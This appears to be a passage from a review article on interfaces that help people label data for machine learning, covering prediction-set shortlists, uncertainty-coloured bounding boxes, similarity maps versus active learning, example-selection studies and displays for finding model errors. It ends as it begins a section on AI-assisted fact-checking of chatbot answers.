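This result is surprising at first, because people in the free version could have followed the same rule voluntarily. The restriction helps by stopping people from rejecting the whole set when they shouldn't. If the set contains the right label 95% of the time, rejecting all of it is usually a mistake. People also don't have to decide when to trust the model, which labellers did badly in most of the experiments so far.

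The accuracy of a restricted labeller is easy to write down:

Accuracy = share of sets with the right label × accuracy when the set has the right label

The hypothetical labeller who scores 75% alone gains from sets that contain the right label 90% of the time only if they pick it more than 83% of the time when it is there (0.75/0.90). That should be easy with two or three candidates and harder with fifty. Higher coverage raises the maximum possible accuracy but lengthens the sets, so the best target is a compromise, which a project has to find by testing people on sets of different sizes.

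This labeller cannot gain at all if coverage falls below 75%. On the hard corrupted photographs with longer prediction sets, the model's ten most likely guesses included the right label only 20% of the time. A labeller restricted to those ten could not score above 20%, while people with no help scored 52%. The prediction sets kept their coverage on the same photographs by growing to 91 labels, but restricting a labeller to 91 labels does not help much.

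Shortlists also create a problem when the labels will train or test a model. A labeller who can choose only from the model's candidates cannot report that they are all wrong, so the error enters the dataset as a human judgement. These errors are especially harmful because they occur where the model was most mistaken. A "none of these" button that sends the image to a second labeller with the full list would expose such errors while keeping most of the benefit of the shortlist. It would also let the project monitor how often shortlists omit the right label, and a rising share of rejected shortlists would suggest that the images had changed.

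### Colouring boxes by uncertainty about their position

Prediction sets show uncertainty about what an object is. Many image-labelling jobs also require people to mark where it is by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each car or pedestrian. Developers of self-driving cars need very large numbers of these boxes, so they usually rely on pre-annotation by a program called a detector. A detector can assign high confidence to the label "car" and still put the box in the wrong place, and the person checking the box can't tell this from the label's confidence score.

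In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a detector that also estimates the uncertainty in the position of each of a box's four edges. They averaged the four estimates and coloured the whole outline of the box on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). Uncertainty tends to be high when something hides part of the object or the image quality is poor.

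They recruited 120 crowdworkers, who each corrected the boxes on 15 street scenes, five from each of three levels of difficulty. Half saw the colours and half saw plain boxes. The group with colours also received instructions to pay particular attention to red boxes while still checking all the boxes, so the experiment tests the colours and the instructions together. Three of the researchers had redrawn the boxes on all the images used, because the dataset's own labels were imprecise and left out many partly hidden cars.

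The measure of quality was intersection over union, the area shared by the labeller's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 100%. If both boxes are the same size and 100 pixels wide, but one is shifted five pixels sideways, the score is 95/105, or about 90%.

| | Overlap with the true boxes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's original labels | 84.7% | – |
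| Detector alone | 86.9% | – |
| People with plain boxes | 88.3% | 26.7 |
| People with coloured boxes | 89.0% | 24.8 |

People shown the colours improved on the detector by about 50% more than people without them, and took 7% less time. The absolute difference was small, at 0.7 percentage points. If every error were a sideways shift of a 100-pixel box, that would be less than half a pixel.

The gain from colours may also be smaller than it looks. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues adjusted for how good the detector's boxes were to begin with, the estimated gain fell from 0.70 to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the drop to the easy images, on which colours could hardly help. But if both groups had started from equally good boxes, the adjustment should have made the estimate more precise without changing it much. Each person saw a random selection of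 images, and the drop suggests that the group with colours happened to get somewhat better boxes. On the medium and difficult images alone, the adjusted gain was 0.55 points and still significant. The time saving is less certain. It is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that colours could not slow people down, although on medium and difficult images it is also significant in the stricter two-sided test.

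The colours changed which boxes people altered. The researchers recorded whether labellers altered each of 10,574 boxes. Without colours, labellers were less likely to alter a box the more uncertain the detector was about it, and they spent their effort on boxes that were mostly well placed already. With colours, they were more likely to alter the uncertain boxes.

This may explain why showing uncertainty helped here but not in Rosenthal and Dey's studies. Their labellers answered one question at a time, and knowing that the system was unsure did not make the question easier. A street scene can contain a dozen boxes, and labellers can use the colours to decide which to look at first.

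The same shift could leave mistakes in the blue, low-uncertainty boxes. People who saw the colours altered these boxes less often than people who didn't, and the regression estimates that their odds of altering a box were 58% lower at the low end of the scale. Leaving correctly placed boxes alone saved time and did no harm, but if some boxes were wrong, people may have taken blue as a sign that they needn't look and left errors they would otherwise have fixed. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not report the final accuracy of the low-uncertainty boxes separately, so we can't tell whether this happened.

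The best available evidence comes from the easy images, where most boxes had low uncertainty. Quality there was about the same in both groups, with a slight, non-significant advantage for the colours, so widespread damage is unlikely. A few blue boxes could still have been badly misplaced, since that would barely change the average over all the boxes in an image.

Fewer errors overall can go together with more errors of this kind. Suppose that a detector misplaces 100 boxes, of which 70 are red and 30 are blue, and that people without colours fix half of each. With colours, suppose they fix 65% of the red ones and 30% of the blue:

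| Misplaced boxes left uncorrected | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without colours | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| With colours | 24.5 | 21 | 45.5 |

The labels are better overall, but they contain 40% more mistakes among the boxes the detector was sure about. A new detector trained on these labels will learn to repeat those mistakes, probably with the same certainty, and the next labellers will see them in blue again. If the detector's uncertainty were a worse guide, so that only half of the misplaced boxes were red, labellers who see the colours would leave 52.5 errors and the display would do net harm.

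Objects that the detector missed entirely have no box to colour. The experiment measured quality only on boxes that the detector had drawn, which people were asked to adjust. The researchers had to add 430 objects to the dataset's original labels, nearly all of them distant or partly hidden cars, so omissions are common in this kind of work. A labeller who goes from one red box to the next may be less likely to notice a car that has no box.

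Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues propose that projects regularly ask people to review some low-uncertainty boxes and record how often they correct them. A project could learn more by also switching the colours off on a random sample of images. If an independent check finds misplaced low-uncertainty boxes or missing boxes more often on the coloured images than on the plain ones, the colours are drawing attention away from them.

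## Maps of a dataset for choosing what to label

Coloured boxes show labellers where to look within an image. But most projects have far more images than they can afford to label, so an active-learning algorithm or a person using a map of the dataset must first choose which ones to label.

### How active learning chooses

In active learning, the project trains a model on a few labelled items and runs it on the unlabelled ones. A rule then selects some of the unlabelled items for a person to label, and the project retrains the model and repeats the process.

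Most rules select items that the model is unsure about. Smallest-margin sampling subtracts the second-highest class probability from the highest and picks the item with the smallest difference. Suppose a model gives an image of a handwritten digit a probability of 0.48 for 1, 0.45 for 7 and 0.07 for 4. The margin is 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03, so the model can barely choose between 1 and 7, and a label would help it learn where one ends and the other begins. Two other common rules pick the item with the lowest top probability, or the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. They do not always agree:

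| Class probabilities | Margin | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.45, 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Smallest-margin sampling picks the first image and the other two rules pick the second. All three skip the last image because its label would probably only confirm what the model already predicts.

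These rules work badly at the start, which researchers call the cold-start or bootstrap problem. A model trained on five labels draws the boundaries between classes almost at random, so the items near them are no more informative than any others. If nobody has labelled an 8 yet, the model has no class for 8. It may classify an 8 as a 3 with high confidence, and the rules will then skip the image most useful to label. Random selection finds every class eventually, but with ten equally common digits it takes about 29 picks on average to find them all.

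### Choosing from a similarity map

A similarity map can show clusters before anyone has labelled anything. To draw one, a program describes each item by a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, and then reduces each list to two, which give the item's position on the screen. The most popular method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each item close to the items it most resembles. Reducing hundreds of numbers to two loses information, so distances between far-apart groups mean little, and groups that differ in the full description can overlap on the map.

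The labeller sees dense clusters, sparse borders between them and a few stray points, and clicks on a point to label it. After each round of training, the map can colour every point by the model's predicted class. If each digit forms its own cluster, labelling one point in the middle of each covers all ten classes with ten labels.

Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing visual-interactive labeling with active learning*, tested this in a three-part experiment. They watched how people chose points, compared the resulting models with those from active learning on tasks of varying difficulty, and varied what the map showed. They also compared labelling one item at a time with labelling several at once. Choosing from a map could beat active learning, provided the map separated the classes well. People also did better when the map showed the model's state as well as the data, for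 example by outlining all the points the model put in one class.

Nobody can tell whether a map meets this condition without some labels. A tidy cluster may contain two classes, and a map of portrait photographs may group people by pose when the project needs their hair colour. Labelling a few scattered points from each cluster is a quick check. If points in the same cluster get different labels, the map is a poor guide for that project.

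From observation and interviews, the researchers identified ten strategies. The first six rely on the layout of the data and the last four on what the model currently predicts:

| Strategy | What the person picks |
|---|---|
| Equal spread | Points far from anything already labelled |
| Dense areas first | Points in crowded regions |
| Centroids first | Points at the centres of clusters |
| Cluster borders first | Points at the edges of clusters |
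| Outliers first | Isolated points |
| Ideal labels first | Items that look most typical of a class |
| Class borders refinement | Points where predicted classes meet |
| Class outlier labelling | Points far from the centre of their predicted class |
| Class distribution minimisation | Points that may shrink the area a class covers |
| Class intersection minimisation | Points where the outlines of two classes overlap |

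### Programs that imitate the people

Observing people doesn't show which of their habits help, so Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*, wrote a program for each of the ten strategies and compared the programs with seven active-learning methods. Each program chose 50 items, one by one, from each of four datasets, and received the correct label every time. The researchers also tested random selection and a "greedy" search that tried every remaining item and kept the one that improved the model most. The greedy search needs all the labels in advance, so no real project could run it, but it shows how much room for improvement there is.

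On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, three strategies (centroids first, dense areas first and ideal labels first) initially did far better than active learning, which overtook them at about the 35th label. It overtook them at the same point when every method began with one labelled example of each digit, so missing classes do not fully explain its early weakness. The ideal-labels-first strategy found all ten digits in 11 picks on average, which is less impressive given that the program starts with a typical example of each class to compare against. Picking outliers early was a poor strategy on most of the datasets.

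The same habits failed on a set of 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were frauds, because crowded regions and cluster centres consist almost entirely of legitimate transactions. Picking 50 transactions at random would have only about an 8% chance of including a fraud. Once the model had an example of each class, picking points where the predicted classes overlap did very well on this dataset, though on the digits it was no better than random. A labeller looking for something rare should therefore not begin with the big clusters.

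The programs used each item's full list of numbers, not its position on a map, so Bernard and colleagues tested the habits without the distortions that a person has to cope with when reading a map. Their results also raise the question of whether a person is needed to pick the items. A program could choose cluster centres first and switch to smallest-margin sampling later, without a map, although the right moment to switch would vary between datasets. People still have an advantage when they know something that isn't in the numbers, such as what a typical fraud looks like.

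### Three pictures of the same data

*Interactive visual labelling versus active learning* (Chegini, Bernard and colleagues, 2020) compared a similarity map with two other ways of visualising a dataset. Nine machine-learning experts worked on 200 handwritten digits (0, 1, 6 and 7) and on World Bank statistics for 192 countries in four income groups. For each dataset, they used each visualisation to choose 30 items to label, one at a time, and the model retrained after every choice.

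| Picture | How an item appears | What people tended to pick |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | One point, near similar items | Cluster centres, then points that seemed to be in the wrong cluster |
| Scatterplot matrix | A point in many small charts, one for each pair of attributes | Cluster centres in a single chart, often one in the middle of the screen |
| Parallel coordinates | A line that crosses one vertical axis per attribute | The highest and lowest values |

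The similarity map produced the most accurate models on both datasets and stayed ahead of active learning throughout. The other two displays also beat active learning, but by less. With parallel coordinates, people noticed the peaks and valleys first, so they began with the richest and poorest countries and neglected the two middle-income groups, leaving the model few examples of those groups to learn from. Some people grew frustrated with this display and picked lines at random from the middle of the screen.

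Active learning often did worse than random selection over these 30 picks. On the digits it caught up with the people as labels accumulated, but on the countries, people using any of the three pictures were ahead of it after about ten labels. Chegini and colleagues point out that active learning often starts poorly and overtakes random selection later, so a 30-label trial tests it at the stage where it is weakest. The people also had an advantage because each worked through the same dataset three times, once per picture, and had practised on similar digits beforehand, while active learning started from nothing on every run. Varying the order of the pictures made the comparison between them fairer but did not remove this advantage over active learning.

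A larger limitation is that the participants never decided on a label. When someone chose an item, a window showed its correct label and the person clicked to confirm it, so the experiment measured how well people select items but not how well they label them. This could have made either method look better than it would in practice. Active learning selects borderline items, which people are more likely to mislabel, and supplying the correct labels prevented those errors. But a map could also mislead labellers, since a doubtful digit in the middle of a cluster of 1s may look more like a 1 than it would by itself.

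### The items nobody clicks on

The participants did make one kind of judgement, and it went wrong with all three pictures. When an item lay close to a cluster, they assumed that it belonged there and did not select it. Chegini and colleagues call this "false labelling", though the participants recorded no label and the data don't show that they made a judgement.

Suppose 50 points form a cluster of 1s, but five of them are 7s written with a faint top stroke. Someone who checks three of the 50 at random has a 28% chance of finding a 7, and someone who checks points near the centre may have an even lower chance. If the model colours all 50 points as 1s, the cluster appears to need no more labelling. Participants easily found points where the model's prediction disagreed with the item's position, because the odd colour stood out. When the position and the prediction were both wrong, they had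 no such clue.

Active learning may also miss the five 7s, because a model that is confident about them gives them large margins and never selects them for labelling. Labelling a few random items from every cluster, including the tidy ones, would give a project some chance of finding them and an estimate of how many remain.

### When people supply the labels themselves

In *Visual Supervision in Bootstrapped Information Extraction*, Berger, Nagesh and colleagues (2018) let ten people choose which names from a large text collection to label as people, organisations, places with a government, or nationalities and other affiliations. One interface listed the 15 names for which the model's predictions were least certain. The other showed a map of 500 names drawn from 40 clusters, on which people could label a group of names with one sweep of a circular brush. Participants had ten rounds of up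 to a minute each with each interface.

Participants labelled considerably more names with the map than with the list, though slightly less accurately, and the map generally produced the better classifier. When the ten people's labels were combined by majority vote, they were 92.5% accurate for the map and 95.4% for the list, according to *Individual User Results*, the study's online supplement. Participants most often confused people with organisations.

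People labelled less accurately with the map even though it showed more typical names, while the list showed names that the model found hard. Many of the extra errors probably came from brushing over groups that contained more than one category. Berger and colleagues found that the larger number of labels made up for these errors. When they combined people's labels under a strict consensus rule, the list's labels became very accurate but so few that the classifier got worse. Under the same rule, the map's labels contained more errors but were far more numerous, and they produced the best classifier of all.

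The two interfaces selected and displayed names differently, so the map alone may not explain the benefit. A list of varied, typical names grouped by cluster might have worked as well. The result does show that choosing from a map can still help when a real labeller makes mistakes, at least when each label takes little effort and the total time is fixed.

### One class at a time

Maps become hard to read as datasets grow. With 1,000 photographs per class, the points already overlap, and colour stops distinguishing classes reliably beyond about 12 classes. *cVIL* (Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner, 2024) replaces the map with one curve for each predicted class, which shows how the images in that class are distributed by uncertainty. Uncertainty is one minus the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 give 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8. The labeller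 can preview the images at the low end and, if they all look right, label that whole range with one click. At the high end, where the top two probabilities are close, the labeller deals with images one by one.

Sixteen people with a computer-science background tried both this interface and a similarity map on sets of 2,000 portraits, sorting one set by glasses and another by black or grey hair. They assigned labels themselves and stopped when they thought every image was labelled correctly, whether by them or by the model. Median accuracy was 98.4% with the class curves and 96.05% with the map, which is about 32 and 79 wrong labels per set. All 15 people in the analysis were more accurate with the curves. The median time was about 16 minutes with the curves and 18.5 with the map, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study detected no difference in mental workload.

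The sixteenth person chose the wrong class before labelling a batch, which ruined the accuracy of the whole set, and the researchers excluded the case. They note that this could have happened with either interface and that a warning would prevent it. But it is a natural risk of any display that lets one click label hundreds of items, and excluding it makes batch labelling look safer than it was in their study.

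Batch labelling also contributed little to the result. The researchers gave batch labels a tenth of the normal weight in training, and people who made more of them did not produce more accurate datasets. The better explanation is that the curves showed people which images the model was uncertain about, while the map showed only the predicted classes. The two classes also overlapped heavily on both maps, and results from the first experiment by Bernard and colleagues suggest that maps do badly in that situation. Comparing the curves with a well-separated map that also displayed uncertainty would be a harder test.

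The study had only two classes per dataset. *Scalable Class-Centric Visual Interactive Labeling* (2025) demonstrates a later version on 6,198 images in 100 classes. The model was 48% accurate with one labelled image per class and 72% accurate after one pass through all the classes. By then 2,910 images had labels, and 97% of those labels were correct. Further labelling brought the labelled share to almost 90%, with 96.1% of the batch labels correct. The method worked poorly where predictions were poor: in one selection of 22 supposed butterflies, only one was a butterfly. The demonstration did not compare the tool with another method, so it shows that the approach can handle 100 classes but not that it is faster or more accurate than the alternatives.

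### Maps for object detection

Choosing images is more complicated when each may contain several objects. *VILOD*, a master's thesis by Holm (2025), describes a tool for labelling photographs of buffalo, elephants, rhinos and zebras. The tool places whole images on a t-SNE map, overlays a heatmap of the model's uncertainty, and marks the images that active learning would choose. The user picks 30 images, draws boxes around the animals, and waits for the model to retrain before picking the next 30.

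Holm compared three ways of using the tool over five rounds: exploring the structure of the map, following the uncertainty, and balancing all the available cues. The balanced approach ended with the best detector, and all three were competitive with automatic uncertainty sampling. The automatic method had a better start here than in the experiment by Chegini and colleagues, because every approach began with a model trained on 40 images. A program had chosen these images by taking the two nearest to each of 20 cluster centres. This automates the centroids-first strategy and removes much of the cold-start problem.

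Holm was the tool's only user and knew exactly how it worked, so the balanced approach's lead may reflect one expert's choices on one dataset. The uncertainty display also has a weakness, because it averages the model's confidence over all the objects detected in an image. A photograph with nine zebras at 95% confidence and one doubtful buffalo at 35% averages 89%, which looks safe on the heatmap.

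## Representative examples and displays of a model's errors

A similarity map shows a labeller more about the data than about the model. To decide what to label next, the labeller also needs to know what the model has learned and where it goes wrong, and the simplest way to show this is with examples of its output. Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft tested several ways of choosing these examples in CueFlik, a program for sorting the results of a web image search.

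### Best and worst matches

Suppose someone searches for "stereo" but wants only product photos. In CueFlik, they pick a few images that fit and a few that don't, and the program learns a rule from these and reorders all the results, up to 1,000 of them. For each image, it measures the distance p to the nearest example that fits and the distance n to the nearest one that doesn't:

Score = 1 − p / (p + n)

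An image at distance 1 from a fitting example and distance 3 from a rejected one scores 0.75. Distance is a weighted mix of differences in colour, edges, shape and texture. The program chooses weights that bring examples with the same label close together and push the two groups apart. If the fitting images are all yellow and have nothing else in common, colour gets most of the weight.

In *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008), 12 people built rules with six versions of the interface. Three versions showed the whole ranking, and three showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Some versions also included images picked by active learning, either in a separate panel or scattered among the others. For each rule, people received a sheet of ten target images, such as product photos, which the researchers had removed from the search results. The researchers measured quality by how far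 the finished rule moved these hidden targets up the ranking.

People who saw only the best and worst matches made better rules, from fewer examples and in less time. All three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in quality was only barely so (p ≈ 0.044). The active-learning images had no detectable effect on quality.

Fogarty and colleagues suspect that the full ranking drew people's attention to the middle, where the rule was least certain. No rule is perfect, so people could always find something there to correct, and they kept adding examples that were hard for the program to learn from. Smallest-margin sampling also picks images like these. A CueFlik rule learns from a couple of dozen examples at most, so it may never get past the cold start.

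### A varied overview

The shorter display in the experiment had both fewer images and more extreme ones. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009), in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, separated these two changes by keeping the number of images fixed. Twenty people used five interfaces, each with 42 images that the current rule accepted and 42 that it rejected. One interface showed the images the rule classified with the most confidence, as in the better versions of the earlier experiment. The other four showed an overview, meaning images selected to represent everything the rule accepted or rejected.

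In the simplest overview, the program picks images one at a time. Each new image should be unlike those already picked but similar to many of those still left out. If there were only one picked image and one other image left, a candidate's value would be

(1 − a²) / (1 − b²)

where a is its similarity to the picked image and b its similarity to the one left out, both between 0 and 1. Some invented similarities show how this works:

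| Candidate | a | b | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of a picked image | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Typical of images not yet covered | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Oddity unlike anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The program would pick the second candidate, and so avoid both repetition and outliers.

The researchers scored each rule by the average position of the hidden targets among roughly 1,000 images, so lower is better:

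| | Surest images | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Target position, final rule | 223 | 178 |
| Target position, best rule along the way | 149 | 128 |
| Seconds to reach the best rule | 120 | 108 |
| Seconds in total | 176 | 197 |

People made better rules with overviews and reached their best rule about as quickly as without them. This is probably because the images a rule classifies with the most confidence closely resemble examples that are already labelled, so labelling those images adds little.

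Two of the overviews showed each chosen image beside its nearest neighbours, so that people could see what the group had in common and label it with one click. These did worse than the overviews without neighbours, with a final position of 197 against 159. The number of images was fixed, so each neighbour took the place of a less similar image, and one participant complained that "too many were duplicated".

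### Knowing when to stop

Whatever the display, people kept going after their rule had stopped improving, and made it worse. The targets slipped by 74 places with the surest images and by 49 with the overviews, although the difference is only marginally significant. If people using the poorer display had stopped at the best moment, the targets would have ended at place 149, well ahead of the 178 that people reached with the better display. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers identified the best moment afterwards from targets people could not see, and some of those moments probably looked best by luck. Still, stopping in time seems to matter at least as much as the choice of images.

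In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2010), the same group tested a history display that plotted the estimated reliability of each successive model, with its top-ranked images. Separately, they tested letting people undo a step, remove an example or return to an earlier model.

*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (2011), the group's own overview of the project, reports that the history display made people spend more time and take more actions without producing better models. Undo helped people produce better models in the same amount of time, and they used it in 68% of the tasks where it was available.

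The plot led people to try to make the line rise. One participant admitted to wanting "the graph to go up" instead of concentrating on the results. The plotted accuracy came from leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard method that sets aside each example in turn, trains the model on the rest and checks whether it classifies the missing one correctly. This tests the model only on examples the person has chosen. If it gets seven of ten right, the plot shows 70%. Adding ten near-copies of examples it already gets right could raise that to 17 out of 20, or 85%, though the model would have learned almost nothing from them.

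### Where two models disagree

CueFlik's users had to judge from a sample of images whether the model was doing well. When a model is already fairly accurate, people instead have to search for its mistakes, because most of what it shows them is right. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023) studied this problem in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, using Sprite, a system for training models on images taken from video.

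Sprite has two displays for finding errors. A timeline plots a model's predictions and confidence frame by frame. Consecutive frames look much alike, so a sudden dip in confidence, or a worker whose predicted size changes from "large" to "small" and back within a second, suggests a mistake. A scatterplot shows each frame as a point, with one model's score on the horizontal axis and another's on the vertical. This can reveal errors even in frames nobody has labelled, because if a classifier labels a frame "no worker" and a detector draws a box around a worker in it, at least one of them is wrong.

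Disagreement makes errors much easier to find, but only some of them. Suppose two models each decide whether 1,000 frames contain a worker, and each is wrong on 100:

| Number of frames | Models err independently | Models often err together |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 180 | 80 |
| First model wrong, second right | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |

In either case, a person who checks the frames where the models disagree will find the first model wrong in half of them, compared with one in ten frames picked at random. But if both models fail on dark or blurred frames, most of the first model's errors will never appear as disagreements. The parsers that Berzak and colleagues studied shared some of their mistakes.

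The models must also predict the same property. Sprite's detector finds workers but does not classify their size, so its output cannot directly contradict a classifier's label of "medium" for a large worker. To find such errors, people have to rely on jumps in the timeline or on frames where the classifier's confidence is between about 0.4 and 0.7.

### What people found with Sprite

Song and colleagues recruited 20 employees of a large technology company, about a third of whom had used machine learning for vision tasks. The study used 40 minutes of video from a hospital construction site and models that were all over 90% accurate. Ten people searched for errors with a query language, which retrieves frames that meet a written condition, such as a low confidence score. The other ten could also use both displays. Everyone had 20 minutes to find errors by the classifier that judged workers'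 size and 20 minutes to find errors by the detector.

The researchers sorted the images into 11 types of error according to why participants thought the model had failed, such as poor light, motion blur or a cluttered background. They reported the average number of images per type, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| | Queries only | Queries and displays |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: images per error type | 6.4 (7.6) | 20.3 (16.1) |
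| Detector: images per error type | 14.5 (15.4) | 32.5 (32.8) |
| Classifier: people who found each type | 3.6 of 10 | 5.6 of 10 |
| Detector: people who found each type | 4.3 of 10 | 6.4 of 10 |

The image counts are totals for a whole group. Multiplying them by the 11 types and dividing by ten people gives about 22 classifier errors per person with the displays and 7 without. For the detector, the figures are about 36 with the displays and 16 without.

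The gain in variety was smaller. By the same arithmetic, each person found about six types of classifier error with the displays and four without, and seven types of detector error with them and just under five without. The number of classifier errors found roughly tripled, while the number of types rose by about half. Many of the extra images were probably near-duplicates. Song and colleagues suggest that the timeline helped people collect runs of similar frames from the same few seconds. The CueFlik results with neighbours give some reason to doubt that ten frames of the same dark corner are much more useful than one or two. But the group with displays also found some rare types of error that nobody in the other group found.

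The standard deviations are large because the footage contained far more of some error types than of others, and they don't measure how much individuals varied. One or two people who collected long runs of frames could have raised a group's total considerably, and the researchers report no significance test for the image counts.

People rated their workload and the system's usability. On a five-point scale, median mental demand was 3 with the displays and 4 without, and median effort was 2.5 with them and 3 without. Both differences were significant at the 5% level, but neither would be after correcting for the five kinds of workload tested. Physical demand, time pressure and stress did not differ significantly. The median usability score was 77.25 out of 100 with the displays and 70.25 without, a clearer difference than those in workload.

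A researcher also helped participants write their queries, so that those who did not know the query language would not be at a disadvantage. Without this help, the query-only group might have found even less. But the helper knew which group each person was in and what the team hoped to find, and could have influenced the results, since a well-chosen query can turn up many errors at once. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the timeline from that of the scatterplot, because everyone in the second group had both.

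The biggest gap is that nobody retrained the models. Song and colleagues considered it but decided that it would make the 90-minute sessions too long. Their experiment therefore measures how many errors people found, and training on those errors may not improve a model much. In CueFlik, the images that were difficult for the model seem to have made rules worse. Retraining one copy of each Sprite model on the images from each group, and another on the same number of random frames, would show whether the images people found improve the models more, without lengthening the sessions.

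Even without retraining a model, a developer can learn from a collection of its errors that it fails in poor light. The collection doesn't show how often the model fails, because people went looking for failures. A project that used these images as its test set would greatly underestimate the model's accuracy.

### Errors class by class over time

To see whether new labels are helping, a project has to compare the model across rounds of training. Projects usually do this with a line chart of accuracy, but accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at telling two particular classes apart. A confusion matrix gives more detail, though only about one model at one moment. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so one cell counts the 7s that the model classified as 9s.

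*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) replaces the number in each cell of a confusion matrix with a small strip or line showing how the count changed over time. It can show several models in the same cell, in different colours.

Researchers who study labelling used it to compare three ways of choosing handwritten digits, all of them carried out by programs. After 50 labels, a model trained on the choices of the greedy search, which knows all the answers in advance, was almost 80% accurate. Smallest-margin sampling reached almost 60%, and picking from dense areas first, as people often do with a map, about 55%. The accuracy curves of the last two looked much the same, but their errors did not:

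| | Smallest margin | Dense areas first |
|---|---|---|
| Main confusions | 8 with almost every other digit | 1 with 3, 5 with 3, 2 with 6 |
| Change over time | 0 and 8 became much easier to tell apart around the 35th label | 7 and 9 became harder to tell apart |

A labeller who saw this could look for more 8s in one case and more 7s and 9s in the other, which they could not have worked out from a single accuracy figure. The display also showed that the greedy search's accuracy dropped suddenly at the 11th label. Until then the model had one example of each digit, and the extra example unbalanced the set and led the model to confuse 0, 4 and 9. These patterns come from one exploratory comparison on one dataset, so some may be due to the particular images chosen.

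Hinterreiter and colleagues evaluated ConfusionFlow through case studies, not a controlled experiment, so it is unknown whether it would help labellers make better choices. Its users were experts, and the CueFlik history plot suggests that ordinary labellers may try to improve whatever number is on screen. Separate charts for each pair of classes direct them to specific weaknesses but also give them many more lines to try to improve.

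The display also becomes impractical with many classes. Ten classes need 90 cells for the possible confusions, 20 need 380 and 100 need 9,900. The researchers found that the display works well up to about 15 classes and is usable up to about 20. Merging classes into broader groups saves space but can hide errors. When they merged 100 classes into 20, "trees" appeared to be the only group that longer training did not harm, but this was because the model was already so bad at telling kinds of tree apart that it could hardly get worse.

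The matrix also needs images with known labels. If people made those labels by correcting the same model's suggestions, the cells where the model most needs attention may look empty.

### Examples in the instructions

The examples in CueFlik and Sprite show people what a model does. Projects also use examples to show labellers what the task is, usually in the written instructions, and these examples can do harm. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language models. Most were sets of questions that crowdworkers had written after reading instructions with a few sample questions.

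On average, 72.7% of a dataset's samples followed one pattern of wording, and about 60% of the questions crowdworkers then wrote followed it too. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a phrase refers to, 36% of the sample questions used the same form to ask for the name of a person or thing, as did nearly 60% of the questions crowdworkers wrote.

This could mean only that some wordings suit some tasks. A question about how long an event lasts will often begin with "how long". To check, Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students, with and without samples in the instructions:

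| | No samples | With samples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration questions in the usual "how long" form | 38% | 68% |
| Quoref questions in the usual "what is the name" form | 8% | 32% |
| Different patterns, duration questions | 10 | 4 |
| Different patterns, Quoref questions | 9 | 5 |

Some repetition occurs without samples, since 38% of duration questions took the usual form even when none were shown. But showing samples raised the share of questions in the usual form by 30 percentage points for one task and 24 for the other, and roughly halved the variety. The test is small, with five questions per person for each task, though the effect agrees with the pattern across the datasets.

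When test questions repeat a pattern found in the training questions, a model's score can overstate its ability. On seven of the datasets, the researchers trained models on all the training questions and compared their scores on test questions with and without the usual pattern. The smaller models averaged 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest, while the larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Training only on questions with the pattern widened the gap for the smaller models, which then averaged 55.9 and 42.2. These models are several generations old, and the smaller gap for the larger ones suggests that current models would be less affected.

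The crowdworkers were writing questions, whereas most labellers judge existing items, so the figures do not apply directly to most labelling. Examples could plausibly affect judgements in a similar way. If every sample of an abusive message contains a swear word, labellers may not flag polite threats. This would differ from anchoring on a suggested label, because the samples would change the labeller's idea of the whole category without suggesting an answer for the item on screen.

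Leaving the samples out would avoid the problem, but labellers might then misunderstand the task. Just adding more samples doesn't help either. Five of the datasets had the pattern more often in the collected questions than in the instructions, and these tended to have relatively many samples. Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied samples, which fits the CueFlik finding that a varied overview worked better than 42 similar images. They also suggest keeping a growing pool of diverse samples and giving each labeller a different random selection. Labellers might then disagree more, since they would no longer start from the same few samples, but a majority vote could average out more of their biases.

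## AI help for people who check facts in chatbot answers

Examples in the instructions can teach labellers what a task is, but labellers need outside evidence to judge whether a particular statement is true. An AI with a search engine can gather that evidence. It will usually reach its own verdict too, so the designer of the display has to decide how much of the AI's work to show labellers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025, later revised), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine ways of showing people the AI's work against giving them no AI help.

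In an earlier talk, *Scalable Oversight*, team member Bridgers (2024) explained that they chose this task because false statements by chatbots are a real safety problem that people already find hard to catch, and because the right answer is less subjective than a judgement of quality or preference. The experiments involve three levels of skill: crowdworkers, a more accurate AI checker, and trained fact-checkers who are better than both. The fact-checkers supply the ground truth, so researchers can measure whether AI help brings ordinary people closer to expert level.

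### The sentences and the AI checker

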